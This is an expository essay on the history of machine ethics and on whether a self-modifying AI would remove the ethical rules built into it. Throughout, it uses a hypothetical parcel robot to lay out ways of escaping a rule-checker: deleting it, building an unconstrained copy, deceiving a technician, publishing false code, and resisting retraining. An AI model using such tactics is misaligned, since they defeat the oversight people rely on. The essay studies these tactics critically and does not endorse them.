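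In *AI Magazine* in 2007, Anderson and Anderson argued from this work that a machine can, at least in a limited domain, derive an ethical principle from examples and use it to guide its behaviour. MedEthEx uses the principle to rank the two actions, and has no other goal that the principle could obstruct. A far more capable machine built the same way would have no reason to delete the principle, but it would also preserve any mistakes in it. The same principle would become an external constraint if a hospital attached it to a robot whose planner counts only the number of patients treated per day.

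The philosopher Thomas Powers proposed a Kantian machine in 2006 but did not build one. Under Kant's test, you may act only on a rule, or maxim, that you could will everybody to act on. Borrowing money on a false promise fails the test, because if everyone in need did it, nobody would believe such promises. Powers suggested that a machine could state its plan as a maxim, extend it to all agents, and look for contradictions. It would then class the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

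Used in this way, the test mostly checks plans that something else has to supply. If a planner with its own goals supplies them, each rejection counts as a loss under those goals. The planner might get around the test without editing it, by choosing how to word the maxims. The parcel robot could describe a dangerous shortcut as "cross this square at full speed at 8.14 on a wet Tuesday with 31 parcels", and everyone could act on that without contradiction. The test becomes part of how the machine chooses only when it shows that an action is obligatory, which gives the machine something to do.

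The roboticist Ron Arkin's 2007 design for armed military robots has a more obvious checker, called the ethical governor, which examines each proposed use of lethal force and blocks any that would break the rules of engagement or the laws of war. A reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that Arkin could bypass disputes between ethical theories because states have already agreed on the laws of war. The governor has the same role as the parcel robot's rule-checker, and it would face the same danger if the robot ever became able to rewrite it and had goals that the laws of war obstruct.

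### *Moral Machines*

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote the first book to survey machine ethics, *Moral machines* (2009). They called the software of existing autonomous systems "ethically blind" because it makes decisions without any explicit moral reasoning. One of their examples is the American power blackout of 2003, when programs at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene.

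They classify designs by where the machine's ethics come from. In a top-down design, programmers start with a theory such as utilitarianism, or a list such as the Ten Commandments or Asimov's Laws, and try to put it into a form a computer can apply. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its standards through something like evolution, or by learning as a child does, without anyone stating what is right. Hybrid designs combine the two.

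This division doesn't settle whether the ethics is a separate checker. A top-down theory can veto a planner's choices, or it can supply the utility function, as in a robot that calculates which action produces the most happiness. Bottom-up training shapes the dispositions the machine uses to choose, so there is usually no separate part to delete. But selection can remove a value that no machine would have chosen to give up, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2004. In a hybrid that adds explicit rules to learned dispositions, the rules will survive self-modification only if the rest of the machine gives weight to what they protect.

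Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down theories take too long to compute for real-time decisions, and they doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was more hopeful about rules. Two computer scientists, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, had already programmed the principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm that is a side effect of doing good from harm used as a means. Their program could also explain its choices in a way people understood.

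The reviewer also thought the book favoured autonomous machines too readily. Nobody needs to teach a lift what to do about people on the track, because its enclosed shaft keeps them out of the way. The shaft is a very good external constraint, and it is reliable because the lift makes no plans and can do nothing to the shaft.

In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote about machines that follow moral principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that wise people don't decide by principles and that machines needn't either. Allen replied that ethical theories may mainly serve to show how actions can be evaluated afterwards, without supplying the reasons for them at the time, and so that the theory might not need to be active in the machine at all. People could use it to review the machine's conduct and retrain it. This is sensible if the machine accepts retraining, but goal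 preservation gives a capable machine a reason to resist it.

The book also discusses the Singularity Institute's subject. Its last chapter, on dangers, rights and responsibilities, begins with the Singularity and the challenge of making sure that AI at least as intelligent as people will be friendly to human considerations. In a talk about the book, Wallach (2010) listed "friendly AI" among the names for the field, next to "machine ethics" and "robo-ethics".

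Wallach and Allen deliberately gave this subject little space. They open the chapter by complaining that articles on building moral decision-making into machines are few compared with the "flood of writing" on speculative futures. Wallach kept returning in his talk to the question of how to get "from here to there", and most of the book is about ethics that engineers could program with technology that was available or expected soon. He and Allen argued that this work couldn't wait, because designers could no longer predict how their more complex systems would respond to new inputs.

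Allen was openly sceptical about the Singularity in 2011 and wrote that friendly AI would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts. He also told Dancy that he would want a much more detailed case about the risks before agreeing that nobody should attempt even limited moral machines. The self-modification objection doesn't provide that case. It doesn't apply to a program that advises on antibiotics and can't alter itself, and abandoning such a program wouldn't make a later superintelligence any safer.

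### Hall's virtuous machines

In *Beyond AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology, reports a worry that self-improving AIs might "remove any conscience or other constraint we program into them", or build successors without it. He associates this worry with the Singularity Institute. The imaginary machine in Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 paper has the same two options.

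The chapter that contains this sentence, reprinted as Hall's *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, is nevertheless optimistic. Hall doubted that any AI would suddenly become able to dominate the world. He thought that only the ten or so largest computers then in existence could match a human mind, that early software would be slow and full of bugs, and that an AI doing research at a human level would add only one more scientist to the field. He expected about a decade between the first general, self-improving AIs and machines significantly more capable than people, and he expected that no single group would control what happened in that time.

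Hall thought such machines would stay moral mainly because it would be in their interest. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and programs that cooperated with other cooperators did well. Hall expected intelligent machines to understand this at least as well as people do. He also expected them to live long enough for their reputations to matter, since an AI can't count on dying before anyone discovers what it did.

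Hall argues that trade with people will remain worthwhile for AIs however productive they become. Hall's example is a worker who can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour and a neighbour, Joe, who can make one of either. In an eight-hour day the worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and they trade 12 widgets for all 8 doohickeys. The worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

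The sums are right, but the only alternative they consider to trading with Joe is leaving him alone. If the faster worker were an AI that could put a copy of itself at Joe's bench, the copy would make 32 doohickeys a day and the AI would have no need to trade with Joe. Hall saw part of this problem. He conceded that AIs could differ in ability much more than people do, and that this might cancel the pressure to return favours. He also observed that any goal gives an agent a kind of self-interest, because the agent would rather use a resource for its own goal than leave it for someone else's. Omohundro developed a similar idea at about the same time.

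Like Yudkowsky in 2004, Hall used the term "invariant" for what stays the same through self-improvement. He advised designers to identify good qualities that were likely to be invariant and to start with those. His candidates included intelligence, knowledge of economics and game theory, and the ability to guarantee one's trustworthiness to others, because no AI that understood these things would regard losing them as an improvement.

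These qualities last because, like the fast sorting algorithm in *Creating Friendly AI*, they are useful for almost any goal. The parcel robot would keep its knowledge of game theory and use it to deliver more parcels. Concern for pedestrians isn't useful in that way, so it is not an invariant in Hall's sense unless it is already among the robot's goals. At most, the robot would behave as if it cared when that helped it deliver parcels.

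The ability to give guarantees could do more, because it gives a machine a motive to keep a rule it doesn't value. Hall had in mind something like open-source software, where others can read a machine's code before dealing with it. Suppose the town opens its main streets only to robots whose published code includes the rule-checker. The parcel robot delivers 80 parcels a day with the checker but 60 without it, because it must then use the back lanes. Deleting the checker would now reduce deliveries, so the robot keeps the checker. But if the robot can publish one program and run another, it can use the main streets without the checker and deliver 100.

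Hall himself applied the self-modification objection when he discussed revenge. A person's anger shows wrongdoers that the victim will pursue them even at a loss. He argued that such emotions would guarantee nothing in a self-improving AI, which "could always edit them out". This is true of an emotion that merely interferes with the AI's goals, but not if revenge is one of those goals, as it was for the parcel robot that deterred thieves.

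Hall concluded that AIs "stand a very good chance of being better moral creatures than we are", mostly because they would understand more and lack some of our inherited blind spots. He believed that people had become better over the last forty thousand years chiefly by becoming smarter, and that ethics and science are, in a surprisingly strong sense, the same thing. His evidence, such as the negative correlation between intelligence and crime, comes from people. Because people share many motives and few can safely ignore everybody else, we can infer little from it about a machine that has other goals and does not need to cooperate, which was the case that worried the Institute. But Hall did not rely on understanding alone. He called an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath" and thought somebody would almost certainly build one.

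### The Institute's papers for the field

In October 2009, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton contributed two three-page papers to a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo. These were the Institute's first papers addressed to machine ethics as a field. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, identified assumptions that machine ethicists usually made about the machines they were designing for:

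- The machines have more autonomy than present ones but less than people.
- People develop the designs step by step.
- The machines operate within a society of human agents.

Shulman and colleagues accepted that these assumptions fit the near future well and make the problem much simpler. They argued that the assumptions need not hold for agents with human-level or greater abilities, and that such agents could have a large enough impact to justify studying them in advance.

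All three assumptions affect whether a machine would gain by removing a rule. In the previous section's example, a robot leaves its checker alone if it estimates that an attempt to remove it would succeed less than half the time, and limited ability keeps that chance low. If designs develop in small steps, an early model's clumsy attempt can warn the designers before a later model succeeds. A surrounding human society provides inspectors, courts and owners, so a failed attempt leaves the machine worse off. As machines outgrow these conditions, a checker that worked for years may stop working even though nobody has changed it.

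Their other paper was about what ethics a machine should have. Some machine ethicists had suggested building machines on consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) replied in *Which consequentialism?* that consequentialism is a large family of theories with many "free variables", settings on which people's intuitions conflict. The LessWrong entry *Moral divergence* describes these variables as the dimensions along which the theories differ.

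One such choice is whether to count total or average happiness. Suppose a machine can bring about a town of 1,000 people with a happiness of 10 each, or a town of 3,000 with a happiness of 4 each. The totals are 10,000 and 12,000, so a machine that maximises the total would choose the larger town, while one that maximises the average would choose the smaller. Neither machine would switch to the other's formula, because the switch would lead to a worse town by its current formula. The designers' guess about which formula to use could therefore become permanent.

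Shulman and colleagues also compared a human-level machine built to follow an ethical theory with a person who professes the same theory. A person who believes in maximising total happiness will usually recoil from killing a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, but a machine that has only the stated theory lacks this reluctance. They concluded that machine ethics couldn't fully succeed without moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

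Designers might learn from moral psychology that people are reluctant to kill. If they added this reluctance as a separate module and left total happiness as the machine's goal, the module would obstruct the goal whenever killing one person would save five. According to the self-modification objection, a capable machine would then have a reason to remove the module. For the reluctance to last, designers would have to make it one of the things the machine values and choose how much weight to give it.

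### Gandhi and Archimedes

In 2011, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated a draft of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, their chapter for a Cambridge handbook on AI. In it, they respond to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" because intelligent entities are clever enough to overcome any barrier. They grant that an AI might have unhindered access to its source code, but say it doesn't follow that the AI must want to make itself hostile.

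In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. Citing Omohundro, they think most self-modifying minds will probably have stable utility functions naturally, so the choice of the first design can have lasting effects. This answers Kurzweil's pessimism about influencing an AI, but not his point that an intelligent AI could overcome barriers, because the pill example concerns only values.

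Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argue against simple rule-checkers on grounds that don't depend on self-modification. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not list a good move for every position, so they had to give up predicting its particular moves and rely on it to search for moves that lead to a win. Designers of an AI that acts in many domains likewise can't list the harmful actions in advance. They have to specify that its actions should not have harmful consequences, and only a system that predicts consequences can meet that specification. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that engineers must verify what the system is trying to do.

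Designers could build a checker that also predicts consequences, but it would have to predict them about as well as the planner does, or it would approve plans whose harm it failed to foresee. The checker would then be about as capable as the planner, and designers would face the same problem of getting its goals right.

A restriction on an ordinary program can fail even when the program has no plan to get around it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that hides applicants' race from the algorithm that recommends mortgages. The approval rate for black applicants falls anyway, and an auditor might find that the algorithm relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. They use the case to argue for systems that people can inspect. The case also shows that restricting a system's inputs can fail because nothing in the system's objective counts against the result.

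Stable goals are a problem when the goals are bad, which Gandhi's example doesn't show because his are good. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. A mind that preserved its goals would have kept that code. Letting its goals change at random would not have helped, because most random changes to an ethical code make it worse. They want to know how an AI programmed by Archimedes could recognise at least some of our ethics as progress, when Archimedes himself couldn't have said what he was getting wrong.

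The same difficulty affects any machine that takes its principles from the judgements of living ethicists, as MedEthEx does. People can retrain an advisory program when medical ethics changes, but a machine that preserved its goals might treat the new ethics as an error. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that perhaps the ultimate challenge of machine ethics is to build an AI that becomes "more ethical than you", and that the discipline must aim for machines that are nicer than people. They also recommend *Moral Machines* as a comprehensive survey.

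### Whether machine ethicists overlooked self-modification

Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, complained that machine ethicists mostly argued about which ethical theory to install and considered only machines at or below human level. They asked researchers to develop systems that provably keep human-friendly values, even under recursive self-improvement. The complaint is largely fair to the systems of the time, because MedEthEx, Powers's proposal and Arkin's governor all rest on the assumption that the machine will go on using the ethics its designers gave it.

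The organisers of the 2005 symposium had also suggested, in the statement that Anderson and Anderson helped to write, that all fear of machine intelligence might come from the idea of autonomous machines without an ethical dimension. If so, adding ethics should remove the reason for the fear. According to the self-modification objection, it would not do so for a machine that is able and motivated to take the ethics out again.

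But the subject was not new to the field. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a paper he submitted to the symposium, wrote that machines more intelligent than people would take over the design of still more intelligent ones. He proposed limiting their growth by having a machine add computing power only when it predicts that the resulting gain in accuracy will increase human happiness overall. Hibbard put this limit among the machine's values, where a machine that cared about human happiness would have a reason to keep it.

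Hall is even harder to reconcile with the charge, because Yampolskiy and Fox themselves cite him as a writer on machine ethics, and he had stated the objection in print by 2007. The Andersons included his chapter "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines" in their 2011 collection. Other ethicists had addressed the Institute's project directly. The LessWrong *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists a 2008 conference paper by Thomas Blake, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. B. Fairweather titled "Robot ethics: Why 'Friendly AI' won't work". The neglect was partly mutual, since the same bibliography omits most machine ethics literature that doesn't treat AI as a threat to human existence.

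Wallach and Allen knew about self-improving machines but chose to write mainly about other kinds. This was reasonable given what engineers could build in 2009, and Shulman and colleagues said the same of the field's assumptions. But that choice left machine ethicists without a detailed account of which of their designs would still be safe in a machine that could revise them.

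## 2012: Muehlhauser and Helm turn the argument on machine ethics

Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked for the Singularity Institute, asked what each of the machine ethicists' proposals would lead to in a machine that nobody could stop. They wanted the field to continue and to produce an ethics that would still work after an intelligence explosion. Most of their chapter is about why human values are so hard to write down, and the self-modification objection takes up one paragraph.

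On 18 November 2011, Muehlhauser and Helm's abstract, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, appeared on the blog of a planned book. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments, and by the end of March 2012 he had replaced the draft with a preprint. Springer published the chapter that year in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, under the heading "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence". The Institute's own version has a new title, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, and minor changes, but the passage on rules is the same in both.

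### The superoptimizer and the Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm avoid the word "superintelligence" because they think "intelligence" gives people false expectations of such machines. According to research they cite, people associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and expect intelligent people to be less dishonest. Their own term, "machine superoptimizer", means a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A superoptimizer might aim to maximise the number of paperclips. Its ability is no reason to expect it to be honest, to decide that it has enough paperclips and adopt another goal, or to respond to moral argument.

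They give the same answer to Hall, who had cited the negative correlation between intelligence and crime as a reason to expect moral machines. They reply that the correlation may depend on how human minds and societies work, which has little to do with machine intelligence.

Much of the later argument about rules follows from the definition. A machine that is very good at making paperclips will remove any rule that lowers the number of paperclips, if it can easily do so. One can still doubt whether anyone will build such a machine, and whether its ethics would consist of rules outside its goals.

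To test moral theories, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years. You must then give it a set of consistent moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone gives it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. In one, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

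The genie has two properties that Muehlhauser and Helm also attribute to a superoptimizer. Superpower means it can reshape reality, so it will achieve its goals by efficient methods nobody expected. Literalness means it acts only on precise specifications of rules and values, without the common sense people use to fill in the rest. If you ask it to maximise pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

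Muehlhauser had attributed both properties to superintelligent machines in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which he first wrote in 2011. There, literalness means that a machine acts on the mechanisms its designers built, not on what they hoped for. A literal machine needn't be stupid, since it might know what its designers had hoped for and still not act on it.

The genie is a poor illustration of the self-modification objection because it never discards a principle. It enforces the code it receives "without exception, not even to satisfy its own (previous) desires". The principles are its goals, and the disaster comes from their content. One reader of Muehlhauser's draft called the comparison forced, and another pointed out that nearly all the later examples concern superintelligence directly and never mention the genie.

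### Rules outside the goals

Muehlhauser and Helm first list familiar faults of rule-following machines. Rules may conflict, leave gaps or forbid every available action, and even a complete and consistent set can cause trouble when a machine applies its rules one after another. They then make a general argument, which implies that writing better rules wouldn't help.

The paper begins with rules about permitted actions or consequences that stand "outside of" a superoptimizer's goals. The machine would get around the intent of the rules in ways nobody can imagine, as a lawyer exploits loopholes but with far more disastrous effects. Because the rules obstruct its goals, it would also use all its power to escape them, by erasing the code that holds them or by building new machines without them. The rules would last only if people could outthink the machine.

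MIRI's FAQ gives a fuller version of the argument. It describes the constraints as "filters" that cancel harmful actions or "censors" that suppress harmful plans, which is almost a definition of an ethical module. If people add a second constraint to stop the machine from deleting the first, it could still build unconstrained machines or trick people into removing the constraints.

Only one of these methods requires the machine to edit its own code, as the parcel robot shows:

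| What the robot does | What happens to the one-metre rule | Does the robot edit its own code? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the checker | The rule is gone | Yes |
| Orders a second robot that has no checker | The rule still binds the first robot only | No |
| Convinces a technician that the checker is faulty | The technician removes the rule | No |
| Pulls a trailer that the checker doesn't count as part of the robot | The robot obeys the rule while the trailer hits people | No |

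Making the robot's code impossible to alter would prevent the deletion and leave the other three methods open.

Muehlhauser and Helm name two people who propose rule-abiding machines, Thomas Powers and Robin Hanson, but the self-modification objection fits neither proposal very well. In a footnote, they say that Powers's Kantian machine would fail because of literalness and superpower. Those problems concern how the machine would apply Kant's theory, not whether it would delete the theory. They cite Hanson, an economist, for a blog post titled "Prefer Law to Values". Laws are outside the machine's source code, and other people or machines enforce them, so the machine can't delete them, though it may break them when it expects to get away with it. The objection fits Arkin's ethical governor for military robots much better, but Muehlhauser and Helm don't discuss it.

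### From Omohundro's barriers to ethical rules

Muehlhauser and Helm cite Omohundro's 2008 paper for the claim that the machine would treat rules as obstacles. They seem to have added the citation after a reader of Muehlhauser's draft suggested it and quoted the relevant paragraphs.

Those paragraphs are about designers who lock up a system's hardware, or hide its machine code, so that it can't improve itself. Omohundro predicted an arms race of measures and countermeasures, but he expected a system to go to great lengths only "if the payoff is great enough". Muehlhauser and Helm's machine does everything in its power to defeat an ethical rule, and they don't mention the size of the payoff.

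Omohundro could assume a large benefit because self-improvement helps with nearly every goal. To reach the same conclusion about ethical rules, Muehlhauser and Helm need a machine that maximises, a rule that conflicts with its goal, a way for the machine to remove or avoid the rule, and a good chance that it will succeed.

A maximiser looks for the best available plan. Suppose the parcel robot instead accepts the first plan that delivers at least 75 parcels a day. It finds an ordinary route that delivers 80 with the checker on, and stops looking. But if the checker caused the robot to fall short of 75 one day in fifty, a robot that maximised its chance of delivering 75 would have a reason to remove it.

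Muehlhauser and Helm make their assumption about maximising in the footnote that excludes the reinforcement learning agents of their time. They mention that such an agent may seize control of its own reward, and that it may never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself, so it can't protect or improve its hardware. A reinforcement learning program therefore doesn't refute their argument by leaving its rules alone or confirm it by cheating.

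The claim that rule and goal will conflict needs the most argument. A rule against injuring pedestrians doesn't hinder a robot that works in an empty warehouse. The drive to acquire resources that Omohundro describes supports the claim better than his remarks about barriers do. In the Memphis talk, he said that more space, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. If a superoptimizer's goal has no upper limit, it could use people's land, food and bodies, and any rule that protected them would greatly hinder it. Conflict is then almost certain, but only for a machine that has an open-ended goal and can pursue it on that scale.

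The machine also needs access to its own code, to the means of building another machine, or to people it can influence. A machine that improves itself by rewriting its software already has access to at least some of its code.

The definition of a superoptimizer makes success likely. Muehlhauser and Helm also make it likely by simplifying the scenario to a single AI, leaving aside the possibility that several might compete for years. If several machines had similar abilities, the others might catch one that had deleted its rules, even where people could not. Omohundro's 2012 plan relied on other intelligent systems for this reason.

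### Rules inside the goals

Muehlhauser and Helm then consider putting a rule such as "do not harm humans" within the machine's goals, and say that this "seems likely to fare no better". Their reason is the ambiguity of the words "harm" and "humans", not self-modification. A literal machine will act on whatever definition its designers give it. If the designers define harm as pain, the machine could rewire people so that they don't feel any.

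MIRI grants in the FAQ that a superintelligence with the goal of avoiding harm "would not be motivated to remove this constraint". Such a machine would keep the rule in its goals and protect the faulty definition of harm. The chapter omits this concession, so a reader could easily conclude that the machine escapes both kinds of rule.

"No better" may be right for a superoptimizer, but it is wrong for weaker machines. Suppose the parcel robot's utility function subtracts 1,000 parcels whenever the robot causes somebody pain. Numbing the whole town would avoid the penalty, but the robot has no way to do that, so it will avoid collisions instead. The bad definition becomes dangerous only when the robot can do something that difficult. A rule in a separate checker stops working as soon as the robot can switch the checker off, which is much easier.

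Designers can't avoid definitions by listing every action the machine must not take, because such a list can never be long enough. MIRI compares this to a cake recipe that says not to use avocados, not to use a toaster, not to use vegetables, and so on.

Muehlhauser and Helm most closely examine hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should maximise pleasure. They consider two definitions of pleasure. Neuroscientists describe it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine using this definition could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to every human sensation, or to a single experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. The second definition is broader and counts any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, as pleasure. A machine using it could build trillions of tiny minds and maximise the signal in each.

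Other utilitarian goals do no better. A machine that minimises suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that satisfies human desires might find it easier to change the desires than the world, partly because people's desires conflict. If two neighbours each want the only house on a hill, the machine can't satisfy both, but it could make both of them want to lie on the ground.

A convinced hedonist could accept a universe full of tiny, happy minds. Muehlhauser and Helm treat most people's dislike of such a universe as evidence that people value things besides pleasure. The dislike is relevant because they are looking for a theory that would produce a universe people want, though it doesn't show that hedonism is false.

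They also look for evidence stronger than intuition. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some gave reasons such as "I like her smile" even when the woman they had originally chosen looked solemn. People who don't know why they made a choice like this will probably have trouble telling a programmer exactly what they value.

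### Learning from cases, and the theories they left out

Several machine ethicists had proposed that a machine could learn moral principles from examples. In 1982, I. J. Good similarly imagined a machine that would work out general theories from behaviour people called ethical. Muehlhauser and Helm object that the machine may learn the wrong principle because of a coincidence present in both the training cases and the cases used to check it. They add that a superintelligent machine will create situations unlike any of the examples.

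They illustrate the coincidence with the story of the army's neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Yudkowsky had used it against Hibbard with a warning that it might be apocryphal, but Muehlhauser and Helm call it canonical. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, it probably never happened. In *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin says the story comes from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a speaker in Los Angeles describe a network that could detect tanks, and had pointed out from the audience that the picture with the tanks was obviously sunny and the one without them cloudy. Muehlhauser put the tanks in sunshine in the chapter and under cloud in the FAQ.

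Examples can fit more than one principle whether or not the story is true, but if the story was invented, it isn't evidence of how often a network learns the wrong principle or how hard that mistake is to correct. In *Singularity FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's text, a reader objected that this was a textbook error that people in machine learning routinely solve. Muehlhauser replied that a textbook error nobody had yet solved was a good example of a fundamental problem. The reader was right about ordinary programs, because engineers can collect new photographs, see the network fail and retrain it. But a superoptimizer might change the world before anyone noticed its mistake, and preserving its goals would then give it a reason to resist retraining.

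Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory would have bad results if a superoptimizer followed it. They name 13 theories they had no space to consider, including W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which the Andersons and Armen had used in MedEthEx. Their objection to learning from cases applies to the principle MedEthEx learned, but they never examine the duties, even though MedEthEx was one of the few working programs in machine ethics. They invite readers to test the remaining theories by imagining a superoptimizer that follows them.

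The test is harder to apply to duties than to pleasure, because a superoptimizer assigns value to states of the world, while a duty applies to an agent's actions. Suppose designers turn the duty to keep promises into the goal of minimizing broken promises. The machine might break one promise to prevent five other people from breaking theirs, or stop everybody from making promises. Neither follows from Ross's duty. A bad result may therefore come from turning the duty into a goal rather than from the duty itself.

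### Value extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Helm's own proposal starts from people's desires about their own desires. In one example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. In another, a sociopath named Anthony reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. They suggest that perhaps a machine should aim at the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had formed those desires in ways they approve of. Philosophers call such accounts ideal preference or full information theories of value. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

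Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation would remove contradictions, make values simpler and bring different people's values closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires may converge to some degree. Johnny and Abir would both dispute that premise, so the example also shows how much the result of extrapolation depends on what designers assume to be true.

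A method from 2004 could already infer a person's utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. As a first step, Muehlhauser and Helm propose using neuroscience to explain those errors. In their account, the brain has a "model-based" system that plans towards goals and "model-free" systems that use less computation and repeat whatever worked before. The planning system might contain something like a hidden utility function that people's behaviour doesn't consistently express.

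Suppose Mary chooses fruit on six days out of ten and cake on the other four. If the cake days are random errors, she seems to prefer fruit only slightly. If brain research showed that habit overruled her planning on the cake days, researchers would disregard those choices and conclude that she strongly prefers fruit.

But somebody has to decide that the planning system is the one to trust. A swindler may plan a fraud carefully and hesitate only because of habits learned as a child. Muehlhauser and Helm want to use the system that people would endorse on reflection, but the extrapolation is supposed to determine what people would endorse.

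The proposal would have researchers learn human values from data, which also seems to conflict with their earlier conclusion that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe", for which they cite Shulman and colleagues, among others. MIRI's FAQ reduces the conflict by recommending detailed models of the processes that produce moral judgements, instead of a search for similarities between cases. An explicit model of those processes could still be wrong, but people could inspect it before giving it to a machine.

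Muehlhauser and Helm say that extrapolation would allow moral progress, whereas a fixed list of values would stop it. Whether extrapolation allows progress depends on where designers put it. A reader in the *Singularity FAQ* discussion described an AI whose utility function represents what people want today. A separate module surveys people's desires and overwrites the function when those desires change. When the AI prepares to improve itself, it discards the module, because keeping it would lead a later version to work for different desires and produce a world that scores lower by today's function.

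That module is outside the goals, so the same thing happens to it as to the parcel robot's checker. The result changes if the AI's goal is to do what people would want on reflection, whatever that turns out to be. New evidence about their wishes then helps the AI achieve its goal, as it did under Yudkowsky's external reference semantics in 2001.

Muehlhauser and Helm leave many questions open, including whose values to extrapolate, which method to use, and whether a machine could carry out the extrapolation without doing unacceptable harm. They also ask how confident anyone can be that the machine will retain those values as it improves itself. Goal preservation gives the machine a reason to retain them but doesn't guarantee that it can. They call for a "reflective" decision theory, which could handle decisions an agent makes after changing how it decides.

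MIRI says in the FAQ that "perhaps the primary difficulty" in designing Friendly AI is building a general intelligence that pursues a chosen goal and keeps it while editing its own code. It adds that no existing mathematical decision theory can do this. In 2004, Yudkowsky had considered keeping the goal stable the easiest of his three problems. When a reader in the *Singularity FAQ* discussion called the claim about the primary difficulty unwarranted, Muehlhauser answered that some people at the Institute disagreed, and that he had already written "perhaps".

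## 2012 and 2013: the replies of Allen, Wallach, Vallverdú and others

Eden and colleagues printed short commentaries after many of the chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú replied to Muehlhauser and Helm. Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines*, replied to Omohundro's 2012 chapter, and Allen alone replied to a chapter that repeats much of Yudkowsky's earlier one on AI and global risk. None of them discusses a machine that deletes its ethical rules. Allen and Wallach come closest when they doubt that a machine would have the motives Omohundro describes. Most of the other criticism concerns the broader account of superintelligence.

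### Whether a real machine would have the motive

Omohundro expects advanced machines to behave like the rational agents of economic theory and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Allen and Wallach reply that this is a poor model of the agents we know. *Homo economicus*, the selfish utility-maximiser of twentieth-century economics, is in their words "among the undead", and they point out that Omohundro's economics textbook dates from 1995. Living things may manage with simple rules of thumb that suit their usual surroundings and that a more calculating competitor can't easily exploit. If this is all Omohundro means by machines being "as rational as possible", they say, his thesis rules nothing out and so yields no predictions.

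Suppose the parcel robot follows a rule of thumb and always takes the quietest open street towards the next address. It never compares 100 parcels a day with 80, so it never finds out how many deliveries it loses to its rule-checker. But suppose it also tries out changes to its software and keeps those that increase deliveries. If it ever tried a version without the checker, it would keep that version, regardless of how it chose its streets. So heuristics protect the checker only if they also limit how the robot changes itself.

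Muehlhauser and Helm have a partial answer in their section on neuroeconomics. Economists had long held that people only behave "as if" they maximised utility. Neuroscientists then found neurons in primate brains whose firing rates encode the expected value of the available actions. In some situations the brain picks the action with the highest value, and in others it takes the first one to pass a threshold. A robot that worked the second way would resemble the one that settles for 75 parcels a day, and might never consider its checker. The research therefore makes expected utility more realistic, but it doesn't show that real agents always maximise it. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument doesn't depend on this, because they stipulate a machine with a utility function, and engineers could build one even if no animal resembled it.

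In their commentary, "Natural Born Cooperators", Allen and Wallach accept that an agent may always defect, but they deny that it must. Even bacteria cooperate through quorum sensing, in which cells release a chemical and change their behaviour together once enough has built up. Biologists also have models of how animals evolve to help their relatives or their group. Allen and Wallach criticise Omohundro for thinking that only the weaker side will feel a drive to cooperate. They read him correctly, since he writes that agents will seek peace if they believe they couldn't take over the other agent.

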